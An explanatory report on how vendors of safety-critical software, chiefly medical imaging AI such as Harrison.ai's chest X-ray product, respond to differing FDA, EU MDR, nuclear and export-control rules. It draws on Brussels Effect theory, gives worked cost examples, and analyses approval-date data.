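# How vendors behave when safety-critical AI rules differ across jurisdictions

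## What a vendor can do when rules differ

Companies that sell safety-critical software abroad usually face different rules in each country. Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure people, such as programs that read X-rays or shut down nuclear reactors. In medicine, a growing share of it uses machine learning, which means engineers train it on examples instead of writing its instructions by hand.

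The Australian company Harrison.ai, which earlier sold its radiology software under the name Annalise.ai, makes a product of this kind for chest X-rays. In Europe, the software highlights suspected abnormalities on the image for the radiologist, according to the company's announcement, *Annalise CXR is CE marked for use in the UK and Europe*. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) cleared it only to flag urgent cases so that a radiologist opens them sooner, not to direct attention to any part of an image.

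### Four responses and how to tell them apart

When rules differ, a vendor can build a single strict version of its product that meets the strictest rules it faces, and sell that version in every market. A sign of this choice is a safeguard, test or restriction that only one country requires but that customers elsewhere also get. Selling the same product in two countries is not enough to show it, because both countries may have the same requirements.

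Regional versions are products whose design, features, settings or authorised use differ by market because the rules differ. Writers on regulation also call this fragmentation. The difference may lie deep in the code, or it may be only a disabled feature and a different paragraph in the user manual. Different versions can also share a name. Harrison.ai's product page, *Chest X-ray*, uses the name Annalise Enterprise for software that puts coloured overlays on the image, and warns that features may not be available in every country. The flag-only product that the FDA cleared in 2025 has the same name, as does a brain-scan triage product that the FDA (2026) cleared the following March. An observer therefore needs the documents behind each country's authorisation, as well as some reason to attribute the difference to the rules rather than to language, hospital equipment or the way insurers pay.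 For the flag-only software, the vendor's launch announcement, *Annalise.ai launches the most comprehensive radiology triage suite for chest X-rays*, provides some evidence by describing it as "tailored specifically for the U.S. market".

Regulatory arbitrage means using differences between rules to reduce a regulatory burden. A vendor can launch first where the rules are lighter, sell only there, or move an activity there. It can also claim less for a product so that it qualifies for an easier regulatory route. All of this can be legal. Arbitrage is hard to demonstrate because it depends on the vendor's reasons, and a European company that launches first in Europe may be starting there because it is home. Stronger evidence would be a vendor changing its launch order soon after the rules change, or passing over a more demanding route that was open to it.

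The chest X-ray case shows how the categories overlap. Harrison.ai contends that manufacturers often sharply limit what they offer in the United States, according to *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026), the company adds that makers remove findings or narrow a product's uses in response to FDA feedback, and that the FDA does not systematically track these changes. A product trimmed in this way is a regional version. It is also arbitrage if the maker trimmed it to qualify for a less demanding regulatory route, but outsiders can rarely tell because they see the final clearance and not the negotiation before it. Harrison.ai was lobbying for lighter US rules when it made these points, so its account of the burden needs support from other sources.

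Withdrawal means leaving a market, or never entering it, because of its rules. A departure leaves traces, such as a notice to customers or a lapsed certificate, but a decision never to enter leaves almost none. A product may also be missing from a country because the market is small or nobody there would pay for it. Several vendors leaving shortly after a new rule takes effect would be fairly persuasive evidence that the rule drove them out. A single company blaming the rules would be weaker evidence, since companies that want lighter rules have a reason to blame them.

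Vendors can also combine these responses, for instance by using the same core algorithm everywhere but making more limited claims about it in one country. The most profitable combination depends mostly on the cost of maintaining several versions and the value of the market with stricter rules.

### Medical devices: permission for a stated use

Medical device regulators authorise a product for an intended use, which specifies a purpose, a group of patients and a group of users. One algorithm with two intended uses can therefore be two devices in law. Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024) point out in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* that the manufacturer writes the intended use and so chooses its regulatory route, although the available routes influence what it writes.

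The United States sorts devices into three classes by risk. According to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, most class I devices need no review before sale, most class II devices need 510(k) clearance, and most class III devices need premarket approval. A third route, the de novo request, is for low- or moderate-risk devices unlike any already on the market. The table summarizes the three routes as described in the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. The last column shows how many AI devices took each route between January 2015 and March 2020, out of 222 counted by Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021) in *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA*.

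| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Low or moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that earlier device, the "predicate" | 204 |
| De novo request | Low or moderate risk, no predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under controls set for the new device type | 15 |
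| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness in their own right, without comparison | 3 |

The 510(k) route is lighter than premarket approval, but by the FDA's own account the average submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. The route affects product design mainly by requiring comparison with an existing device, called a predicate. In February 2018 the FDA granted a de novo request from Viz.ai for software that spots a type of stroke on brain scans and alerts a specialist. That decision created a new device type, triage and notification software, and by July 2022 another 30 devices had followed through 510(k) under the same product code, as Hillis and colleagues report. Later devices must also fit the type's definition, which excludes software that marks or highlights a location in the image, according to the regulation as reproduced by FindLaw.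 Hillis and colleagues suspect that some makers leave out new features to keep their products similar enough to a predicate.

Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software is in this triage category, so it cannot mark findings for American radiologists. The United States does allow some software to do so. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved several kinds of image-marking software, including software for lung nodules on X-rays, from class III to class II, which opened the 510(k) route to them. In *Qure.ai nets six new indications cleared by the FDA* (2026), the Indian company Qure.ai announced clearance for software that highlights chest X-ray findings, and Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports another clearance in September. The obstacle for a vendor is that each type of software needs its own evidence.

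In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let companies that already held a clearance expand their radiology software without a new 510(k), subject to monitoring after sale. The FDA refused in April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency held that tests suited to software that detects an abnormality do not suit software that scores how suspicious it looks. It also held that one clearance does not show that a company will develop the next product competently. FDA reviewers had put on hold every application for the devices cleared under one product code over several years, in each case partly over performance testing, and many of those applicants already held an earlier authorisation. The FDA took this as a reason to keep checking, while Harrison.ai took it as a sign that the FDA asks for the wrong evidence. The holds are consistent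 with both readings, and choosing between them would require an analysis of the individual deficiencies.

The European Union has no central agency of this kind. A device needs the CE mark before sale, and most medical AI must first be certified by a notified body, a private organisation accredited by a government. The manufacturer chooses one of about 40 notified bodies, whose certificate is valid across the EU. The EU system does not use predicates. Muehlematter and colleagues found that approval documents were public in the United States but barely available in Europe, so comparisons of the two often rely on regulatory documents for the United States and vendors' marketing for Europe.

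European rules have become stricter, so the findings of any study of them depend on its date. Under the old Medical Device Directive, manufacturers of class I devices, the lowest risk class, declared their own compliance without an outside check. Muehlematter and colleagues found that 85 of 240 AI devices (35%) CE-marked between 2015 and early 2020 were in that class. They also noted that requirements could vary from one notified body to another, which gave manufacturers some room to shop around within Europe.

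The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced the directive and has applied since May 2021. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa at least, and in class IIb or III where a wrong decision could seriously harm or kill the patient. Most diagnostic AI that manufacturers once self-certified therefore needs certification by a notified body, although the EU gave older devices a transition period and later extended it. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software holds a class IIb certificate, according to *Annalise Enterprise CXR granted CE Mark under MDR class IIb*. Class IIb is not equivalent to the American class II, because each system defines its classes separately. Data from before 2021 reflect vendors' choices between the FDA and the EU's earlier rules.

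### Nuclear plants: permission for a site or a design

Nuclear regulators license power plants. They review the instrumentation and control system (the sensors, computers and logic that monitor a plant, run it and shut it down) as one part of the plant's safety case, along with its pumps, backup power and accident analysis. Some regulators also assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this through design certification, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation does it through its Generic Design Assessment.

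The plant's operator normally holds the licence and answers to the regulator, so the rules reach the control system's supplier largely through its contract with the operator. Unlike a CE mark or a 510(k) clearance for a medical device, approval at one plant does not give the supplier a general right to sell the same equipment across the country. Some regulators review a supplier's general-purpose platform separately, but each plant still has to justify its own use of it.

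This makes national differences harder to interpret than in medicine. If plants in two countries have different backup controls, the regulators may have required the difference, the utilities may have had different preferences, or the reactors may differ. Comparing one reactor design across several regulators' reviews removes much of that ambiguity.

### Export controls: limits on what leaves the country

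Medical and nuclear rules protect people where the product operates. Export controls restrict what a vendor may sell or transfer to foreign customers, whatever the law in the customer's own country. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, last updated in January 2001, describes a clear case. American law did not restrict the use of encryption at home, but for years the State Department's general policy was to allow exports of commercial encryption with 40-bit keys, with exceptions for some buyers such as banks. A cipher that IBM completed in 1971 could already use 128-bit keys. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key.

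Under export controls on encryption, the stricter rule applies to the version sold abroad and requires a weaker product. A vendor that sold one version complying with that rule would also be selling the weakened software to domestic customers, who gain nothing from it. American software companies complained, however, that developing separate products for home and abroad was impracticable. Export controls can split a market by buyer as well as by country, since the American rules let some foreign banks and subsidiaries have stronger encryption than other buyers in the same country.

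Only some of the evidence on these three kinds of rule concerns AI. Studies of medical AI and of company responses to the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI across sectors, deal with machine learning directly. The American export controls on advanced AI chips do too, although they restrict the hardware on which developers train and run models. Encryption software and nearly all nuclear control systems are conventional, meaning that engineers specify their behaviour in advance and can test them against the specification.

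Conventional cases still offer evidence on the cost of maintaining several versions and the effect of licensing on sales. They are a weaker guide where a trained model's behaviour depends on its data. For the 2025 clearance, Harrison.ai tested its chest X-ray software on 3,252 cases from four American hospital networks, and it has since urged the FDA to accept more evidence from abroad. An encryption vendor has no comparable need for local testing. In other respects, machine learning makes regional versions cheaper. Harrison.ai's customers outside the United States can adjust the threshold at which the software reports each finding, so a vendor could make its software behave differently in two countries by changing a setting.

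### When "strictest" has a meaning

Safety rules cannot always be ranked by strictness. Country A's rules are clearly stricter than country B's only if every product that passes in A also passes in B. The two sets of rules are then nested, and a vendor that builds for A can sell in both countries.

Encryption rules were nested in this way, because any product weak enough to export was also legal at home. Rules on single features of medical devices can be nested too. The American clearance for Harrison.ai's software covers patients aged 22 and over, because the FDA's device rules treat anyone younger as a child. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Annalise Enterprise CXR*, a British register entry, gives 16 and over. Similarly, European rules allow marking but do not require it, so a vendor could in principle sell a flag-only product on both sides of the Atlantic. Harrison.ai could have sold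 a single strict version in both markets but did not, presumably because European radiologists would have lost the overlays.

Taken as a whole, two jurisdictions' device laws usually overlap, but each requires some things the other doesn't. For the product code that covers most of Harrison.ai's chest findings, the FDA requires an area under the curve above 0.95. This is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Harrison.ai's findings scored between 0.972 and 0.989. The MDR sets no fixed minimum and ties the required performance to the maker's claims, but it requires makers to keep gathering clinical data after sale, which the FDA requires of such devices only in particular cases. Software that scores 0.93 with a good follow-up plan might pass in Europe but would fail in the United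 States, while software that scores 0.96 with no such plan could do the reverse. A vendor that sells a single strict version in both markets has to meet both sets of requirements, which together are more than either regulator requires.

A vendor that wants a single version everywhere can still end up with different ones because of timing. The FDA lets a maker get advance approval for a list of future software changes, under a predetermined change control plan. Hillis and colleagues note that the MDR has no such mechanism, and that the treatment of a change there depends on whether it counts as substantial. A company could therefore ship a planned improvement to American hospitals immediately while European hospitals run the old model until a notified body has reviewed the new one.

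Sometimes *A* and *B* share nothing. If one country required marks on every X-ray and another banned them, no single product would be legal in both, but a vendor could sell a different version in each. Regional versions may not help when the rules govern a company's conduct. The American embargo on Cuba binds the foreign subsidiaries of US companies, and the EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids companies in the EU to comply with it. If a German subsidiary of an American software company receives an order from Havana, it cannot resolve the conflict by changing its product. It has to obtain an exemption from one side, find a commercial reason for declining the order that European authorities will accept, or break one of the two laws.

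## Theory: when one version for all markets pays

Selling the same product everywhere can cost a vendor money even where the law allows it, because customers in countries with lighter rules may dislike the restrictions or refuse to pay for the extra safeguards. Making a separate version for them also costs money. Lawyers and economists have worked out when a single version pays, mostly by studying cars, chemicals and online privacy.

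### From California to Brussels

The best-known account is the chapter "The California effect" in David Vogel's *Trading up* (1995). Vogel argued that California had led the United States on car exhaust limits since the early 1970s. The state was too large a market for carmakers to give up, and building one kind of car in bulk was cheaper than building two, so they had a reason to meet the Californian limits in every state. Once they had paid for the cleaner engines, they also had some reason to want similar laws elsewhere, because those laws would burden rivals that did not sell in California.

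The California effect concerns both products and laws, but statistical tests have mostly looked at laws. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, found that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards of their own. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, compared the costs of pollution control across American states from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. The two results are compatible because every car sold in California has to meet the state's limits, while a steel mill in Ohio can sell steel there without meeting the state's limits on smoke. Neither study tested whether manufacturers sold the cleaner product in places that did not require it.

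In *Exporting Standards* (2014), the legal scholar Anu Bradford applied Vogel's idea to the European Union and called the result the Brussels Effect. The effect is de facto when firms apply EU rules to what they sell elsewhere, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into law. Bradford argues that often only the de facto effect occurs, since much of global business follows EU rules while other countries leave their laws unchanged.

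Bradford sets out several conditions for a strict jurisdiction's rules to spread abroad. Its market must be valuable enough that foreign firms will comply with its rules to stay in it. It also needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to shut out firms that break them. Its voters and officials have to prefer strict rules, because a lenient rule gives firms no stricter standard to apply abroad. Finally, the rules have to apply to inelastic targets, which cannot easily move to another jurisdiction. European consumers mostly stay in Europe, whereas a company can incorporate elsewhere and a shipowner can change a ship's flag.

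These conditions explain why foreign firms obey EU rules on what they sell in the EU, but not why a firm would follow the same rules in Brazil. To explain that, Bradford adds non-divisibility, which means that the firm cannot keep different standards in different markets, or that doing so costs too much. The obstacle may be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended worldwide, although the American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle may also be technical, as when Google had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe. Most often it is economic. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the product.

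Many products are divisible. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and an employer can give its French and American staff different holidays. Bradford also puts cars in this group, because manufacturers use different technologies to meet different national emission standards. This is a problem for the theory, since the California effect was named after the effect of California's rules on cars. Carmakers can evidently fit different engines when the saving is large enough, so an industry can become divisible over time. Bradford expects technology companies to look for ways to separate markets that they cannot separate today.

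### A worked example

Whether one version pays depends on a few amounts, shown here in a simplified example with invented figures in millions. A vendor can earn 40 in a market with strict rules and 60 in a market with lax ones. Meeting the strict rules has a one-time cost of C. Building and maintaining a second, lighter version for the lax market costs F. If the vendor instead sells the strict version in the lax market, it loses d there because some customers go elsewhere or pay less.

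| Costs | Single strict version | Regional versions | Lax market only |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 15, F = 10, d = 4 | **81** | 75 | 60 |
| C = 15, F = 10, d = 12 | 73 | **75** | 60 |
| C = 50, F = 10, d = 4 | 46 | 40 | **60** |

In the top row, the single version earns 40 + 60 − 15 − 4 = 81, while two versions earn 40 + 60 − 15 − 10 = 75. If customers in the lax market dislike the strict version more, so that d rises to 12, two versions earn more. If compliance costs 50, the vendor earns the most by withdrawing from the strict market.

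A vendor that serves both markets earns 40 + 60 − C − d with one version and 40 + 60 − C − F with two, so it should sell one version if d is below F. A vendor that stays out of the strict market earns 60. Serving that market is better if its revenue of 40 exceeds C plus the smaller of d and F.

The size of the lax market affects this decision through d. A vendor that loses 4 on sales of 60 loses a fifteenth of its revenue there. If the lax market were worth 180 and customers reacted the same way, d would be 12, and the vendor would make a second version because it costs only 10. A large market with light rules thus weakens the Brussels Effect even if the EU's own market stays the same size.

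The vendor's size also matters. A company a tenth as large would earn 4 in the strict market and 6 in the lax one, but much of C would stay the same. Technical documentation, for example, takes about as long to write for ten customers as for a hundred. The same regulation can therefore lead a large company to comply everywhere and a small one to leave the strict market.

A cheap second version can also keep a vendor in the strict market. If C is 29, d is 12 and F is 10, the vendor stays, because 29 + 10 is less than 40. If it could not make a second version, serving the strict market would cost 29 + 12 = 41, and it would leave. Regulators who want a single strict version everywhere could lose some vendors by making it harder to sell different versions.

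The rule assumes that the strict version is legal in the lax market. If the two countries' rules only partly overlap, one version pays only if d covers the sales the vendor loses in each country by complying with the other's restrictions.

### Where a product forks

The illustration does not explain what determines d and F for AI. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) examined that question in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. They describe the same two decisions: whether to stay in the EU market and, if so, whether to sell the EU version elsewhere. The cost of developing a compliant product does not affect the second decision because the firm has already paid it.

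In their account, d is the revenue a firm loses when foreign customers like the EU version less, plus the running cost of compliance for each additional customer. F is mainly the cost of duplicating development and upkeep. It also includes separate paperwork for other countries' regulators and the cost of telling which customers fall under which law. They expect that last cost to be low, since a vendor could probably rely on an app store's country setting or an IP address.

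The running cost of compliance depends on the requirement. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate made for the European Commission that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Once a company has one, extending it to products sold in other countries may cost little. Human oversight, by contrast, takes more staff as the number of users grows. According to a 2021 report, between 15,000 and 35,000 people moderated content for Facebook. A firm that has to hire on that scale has good reason to limit the hiring to markets where the law requires it.

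The loss d can also be negative. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, customers in Australia and New Zealand treat the CE mark as a sign of quality. A vendor may also fear criticism for giving some customers a less safe product. If the strict version sells better even where nobody requires it, a single version is more profitable, however cheap a second version would be.

F depends on where in the development process the two versions separate, a point Siegmann and Anderljung call the fork. A developer designs a system, collects data, trains a model, often fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular use), tests it, and gives customers access. A requirement that affects only the last stage produces a late fork. For example, Tesla used a software update to limit its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An operator that has to tell European users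 they are talking to a chatbot can add a line of text for them alone.

Creating a separate version costs more when the fork comes early in development. If the law requires less biased training data, or a model that copes better with unfamiliar conditions, the developer may have to collect new data and retrain the model. Keeping the old model for other countries then means maintaining two systems, each of which learns from only some of the users. This cost is highest for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many products. Training one is expensive compared with serving another customer, so training a second version adds a great deal to the developer's costs.

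An early fork does not favour a single version if the law requires the fork. The Commission's draft of the AI Act asked developers to take account of where customers would use a high-risk system. If regulators read this strictly, so that European products needed European training data, a developer would have to train a separate European model and would have little reason to sell it in Asia. Siegmann and Anderljung add that firms whose products already differ by country will probably keep them different, since they have already paid to run two systems.

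### The forecast for medical devices

Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto Brussels Effect for only part of the AI Act. Many of the uses the draft called high-risk, such as border control and welfare decisions, are government uses, and governments tend to buy from local suppliers. Credit scoring is also mostly national. They thought medical devices were among the products most likely to show the effect, provided the Act added new requirements.

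They gave several reasons. The EU is one of the largest buyers of medical devices, so manufacturers are unlikely to leave. Device makers tend to design one product for both American and European rules and sell it worldwide, because a product that passes both can enter many other markets. Much of the development cost goes into studies of safety and effectiveness, and a separate version might need its own. In the example's terms, revenue from the EU is high, and F is high because of the studies.

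The argument about studies is weaker for software than for implants or surgical instruments. It works best when one study satisfies several regulators, but Harrison.ai needed American cases for its American clearance even though its software was already on sale elsewhere. If each regulator wants local evidence, the vendor pays for two studies even if the product is the same, so a single version saves less. Vendors can also make some changes without training a second model. For example, a vendor can hide the coloured overlays on an X-ray by changing the display, and the American evidence then has to support a narrower claim.

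The forecast may still hold for some requirements. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect more likely for risk management, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity than for rules that firms can meet with superficial changes. A company could write one set of technical documents for all its customers and test one model to the European standard, yet still let the model do different things in different countries. Its engineering and documentation would then show a Brussels Effect even though it sold regional versions. Launch records and device makers' statements about the Act are evidence about different parts of the forecast.

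Others doubt that the AI Act will spread as far as the EU's privacy law did. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that regulators facing a technology this uncertain are more likely to watch and borrow from one another than to follow the EU, and that much of the Act is too open-ended to serve as a fixed standard. Crum also questions whether a few large companies will dominate the AI market as they dominate internet platforms. This matters for Siegmann and Anderljung's argument because large multinational firms are best able to spread the cost of compliance. Crum reasons from the text of the Act and the nature of the market because it was too early to observe how firms would respond, a limitation shared by the 2022 case for diffusion.

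### When the cost grows with the difference

The worked example assumes that a second version costs the same whether it changes a menu or the whole design. Grossman, McCalman and Staiger (2021), in *The “New” Economics of Trade Agreements*, model a cost that depends on how much the versions differ. Each firm sells a brand in two countries and chooses where to place each country's version on a line, which might represent how much safety equipment a car has. Customers in each country have a favourite point on the line once they take price into account. If the home version is at *a* and the export version at *b*, the firm pays a fixed cost Φ(|*a* − *b*|), which rises at an increasing rate as the gap widens.

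When no rule constrains its design, a firm in this model makes its two versions more alike than buyers in either country would like. Moving each version slightly away from what its buyers most want, and towards the other version, loses almost no sales but noticeably reduces design costs. The firm changes the export version more, because shipping costs lead most firms to sell more at home.

In another invented example, the two countries' favourite versions are 14 steps apart. The firm loses 3*x*² if its home version is *x* steps from the home favourite, but only *y*² if its export version is *y* steps from the foreign favourite, because it sells less there. A gap of *z* steps between the two versions costs another *z*². The total is lowest, at 84, when *x* is 2 and both *y* and *z* are 6. Selling each country its exact favourite would cost 196, and selling one compromise version would cost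 at least 147. A foreign competitor in the mirror-image position would be only 2 steps from the foreign favourite, compared with the exporter's 6.

Imported products should therefore suit local customers less well than domestic ones, even if every firm tries to please them. So an American program that seems poorly adapted to European hospitals is not in itself evidence of arbitrage. Grossman and colleagues conclude that rules forcing imports and domestic products to be identical would be inefficient, and so would complete harmonisation between countries.

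The model's smooth cost fits engineering better than approval, because a new certificate can cost about as much for a small change as for a large one. If any difference between versions added 70 for a second approval, two versions in the example would cost at least 154, and the single compromise would be cheaper at 147. Regulated products should therefore be either identical across countries or different enough to justify a separate approval, unless regulators approve small changes cheaply.

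Some evidence suggests that adaptation costs affect trade. Schmidt and Steingress (2022), in *No double standards*, studied cases between 1995 and 2014 in which standards bodies in different countries adopted the same voluntary product standard. Trade in the affected products rose by 0.59% on average. Among French exporters, only the largest quarter gained, and their export sales rose by 1.1%. This is consistent with adapting a product having a high fixed cost that only large firms can recover. The data did not identify which firms adopted the standards, and the standards covered everything from screw threads to dental implants, so these percentages are a poor guide to the cost of adapting medical software.

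Grossman and colleagues also examined mutual recognition, under which each country accepts products that meet the other's standard. Suppose each government sets a single standard. If a second version is cheap, firms will still build to the standard of the country they export to, because customers there prefer it. If a second version is expensive, they will export the domestic one, so a firm from the country with the laxer standard will sell the lax version in both markets. Selling the same product everywhere is therefore evidence of a Brussels Effect only if the EU would have refused a product built to a laxer standard.

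Recognition by one side alone, by contrast, makes the single strict version cheaper to sell without changing the cost of a second version. If a small country with its own rules accepts the CE mark, as Siegmann and Anderljung say New Zealand has done for some products, a vendor with a CE-marked product can sell it there without another check.

Whether mutual recognition is a good policy depends on who bears the harm from a bad product. When a product affects only its buyer, Grossman and colleagues find that mutual recognition produces the best overall outcome, provided that each government can set at least two standards. It also stops governments from using product rules to drive out foreign competitors, which they would otherwise have an incentive to do. It fails when products affect other people, because a government could approve a lower standard for exports, and its firms would gain while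 people abroad bore the harm. A nuclear accident clearly harms people who did not buy the product. Medical AI arguably can too, since hospitals buy the software and patients are harmed by missed diagnoses. For products like these, Grossman and colleagues favour negotiating standards directly.

### Arbitrage and races to the bottom

Instead of changing its product, a vendor can move to another country. In the theory of the race to the bottom, businesses move to countries with lighter rules and governments lower their own standards to keep them, until most countries have rules like those of the most permissive one. Firms can also exploit differences between rules without any government changing them, which is arbitrage but not a race to the bottom.

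The evidence has mostly not supported the general theory. Bradford notes that some businesses have moved to countries with weak pollution rules, but not in large numbers. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, analysed when 129 countries adopted car emission standards over two decades and found a race to the top, including among poor countries. Saikawa attributes it to governments trying to keep their industries competitive in export markets that had their own standards. Car standards favour this result because they apply to the product, so an exporter cannot avoid them by moving its factory. Firms can more easily escape taxes on profits and rules on where they incorporate, so the general theory fits those cases better.

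Medical AI and nuclear equipment resemble cars in this respect. Patients and power stations stay where they are, so a vendor cannot avoid device law by serving a French hospital from a country that has none. It can still choose the order of its launches, or where it does research and raises money. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some firms to develop AI for other markets first and decide later whether to pay for EU compliance. A vendor that waits a year for approval in the strict market can still earn its 60 in the lax one, and has no reason to hold back unless an early launch would spoil its later application. We should therefore expect arbitrage to affect launch dates even for products that eventually reach every market. The first launch should be wherever approval is quickest, which may not be where safety standards are lowest.

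A vendor can also claim less for its product. In the case where compliance cost 50, the vendor did best by withdrawing and earning 60. Suppose instead that it removes some features for the strict market, so that compliance costs only 15 but customers there pay 30 instead of 40. If it keeps the full product in the lax market and spends 10 on maintaining the second version, it earns 30 + 60 − 15 − 10 = 65. The strict market then gets a reduced product instead of none. That is what the regulation intended if the removed features were unsafe, but patients lose something if the features were useful and merely expensive to prove. The vendor's profits are the same in both cases.

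*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a different kind of race in AI, in which governments weaken safety oversight because they fear falling behind a rival power. Its main examples are the United States and China. Abiri argues that deregulating gives no lasting advantage because capabilities spread too quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This argument concerns what governments gain by deregulating, and is not evidence that vendors move to the countries that do so. Abiri also cites a 2025 paper by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who predict that AI regulation will remain largely fragmented, with occasional harmonisation. If they are right, vendors will have to choose between one version and several for a long time.

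### What each kind of product should show

For medical AI, F is small when the versions differ only in a software setting or the wording of the manual. Vendors should then sell regional versions wherever customers in the less strict market value a feature that the stricter market forbids. F is large when a regulator requires changes to the training data or the model itself, and vendors should then keep a single model. The most likely result is one model with different functions switched on in different countries. If a vendor withheld a popular feature even where it was legal because one country had banned it, that would be evidence against the theory, unless approval for a second version cost more than the feature was worth.

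For nuclear control systems, F is large when the difference concerns the architecture, meaning how the systems that run the plant, shut it down and back each other up fit together. Changing the architecture means redoing the design, testing and safety analysis, which favours carrying a strict country's architecture into later sales. But d works against this, because the supplier has to build the physical equipment for a backup system again at every plant, and a utility whose regulator does not require it may not want to pay. If the same reactor has different control architectures in different countries, the theory implies that either the extra equipment was very costly or one country's rules did not permit the other's design. Smaller differences, such as an added display or alarm, should be common.

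Under export controls the lax market is the vendor's own country, and d should be high there because complying means weakening the product. A seller of encryption software could in principle change the key length cheaply, so in theory it should sell a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. Sellers who shipped the weak version to everyone must have found a second version harder to manage than a change of key length suggests, or had customers who did not notice the difference. For hardware, the cost of a second version depends on whether the maker can limit a finished chip or has to design a new one.

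## Approval records: which medical AI reaches which market, and when

If medical AI vendors take advantage of lighter rules, the dates their products reach each market should reflect it. Muehlematter and colleagues compiled a matched set of these dates from their 222 American and 240 European devices, counting Turkey, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as part of Europe. All of these products reached the market before the MDR applied.

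### Four months earlier in Europe

Of these devices, 124 appeared on both lists, 98 had only US authorisation, and 116 had only a CE mark. The paper reports the overlap as 27%, which is 124 divided by 462, the sum of the two lists. That sum counts each shared device twice. There were 338 distinct devices, so 37% were on both lists.

Of the 124 shared devices, 80 got the CE mark first and 44 FDA authorisation. For those that went through 510(k), the CE mark came a median of 137 days before the American clearance. The lead was 166 days in a regression that adjusted for the maker's country and size, the medical specialty, the type of user and the US route. Muehlematter and colleagues suggest that Europe's decentralised and less rigorous review may explain the order, but say the question needs more analysis.

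A lead of 137 days is close to the FDA's median review time, which was 133 days in a sample of 691 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2024, according to the consulting firm BCG's article *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Stake a Claim on Medtech*. About a third of the CE-marked devices were in the self-certified class I. If a vendor declared such a device compliant in Europe and applied to the FDA on the same day, the device would usually appear to have launched in Europe about four months earlier than in the US. The difference in rules would explain that gap, even though the vendor had favoured neither market.

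In this sample, the median European lead was shorter for devices that faced heavier American review, the opposite of what we would expect if vendors went to Europe to put off that review. The median lead was 137 days for 510(k) devices and 117 days for the five de novo devices. For the three devices that needed premarket approval, the FDA's decision came first, by a median of 18 days. The last two groups total only eight devices, which is weak evidence, and eye-imaging software, which went through more demanding American trials, had a far longer European lead.

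### Home markets and small firms

The 98 devices with only US authorisation are hard to explain as arbitrage, because their makers had already satisfied the FDA and many could have added a CE mark at modest cost under the old directive. Country figures from Muehlematter and colleagues imply that American companies made 86 of the 98. American companies made 126 of the 222 devices on the US list, and only 40 of those also had a CE mark, compared with 84 of the 96 foreign devices. Many American makers apparently found their home market large enough, while foreign devices that went through FDA review had usually been approved in Europe as well.

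Software that finds broken bones on X-rays shows the same pattern on a small scale. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a review of diagnostic accuracy, covers seven products. Three, from companies in Sydney and Paris, had both FDA clearance and a CE mark. Two from Imagen Technologies in New York had only FDA clearance, and two from companies in Paris and Copenhagen had only a CE mark. Every product with a single authorisation therefore had it in its maker's home market, where a company would probably start whatever the rules were.

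Company size matters too. Muehlematter and colleagues defined small companies as those with fewer than 500 employees or less than $38.5 million in annual revenue. Large companies made 38 of the 124 shared devices (31%), but only 9 of the 98 US-only devices (9%) and 9 of the 116 Europe-only devices (8%). Of large companies' CE-marked devices, 81% also had US authorisation, compared with 45% of small companies' devices. This is what one would expect if entering a second market has a high fixed cost.

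That cost seems more likely to come from entering any second market, where a small company needs salespeople, local hospital contacts and customer support as well as an approval. If the cost were mostly regulatory, small companies' products should have been concentrated in Europe, where the rules were lighter. But small companies made only slightly more of the Europe-only devices (107) than of the US-only ones (89).

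### After the rules changed

The arrival of the MDR in May 2021 allows a more direct test for arbitrage, which is whether vendors then changed their launch order.

New European products became scarcer around that time. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) examined 173 CE-marked radiology products on sale in March 2023. Of these, 33 had entered the market in 2019, 44 in 2020, 24 in 2021 and only 4 in 2022. Meanwhile, yearly entries on the FDA's list of AI devices rose from 114 in 2020 to 163 in 2022 and 335 in 2025, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. By September 2026 the list held 1,614 entries, of which 1,230 were in radiology and 1,553 had come through 510(k).

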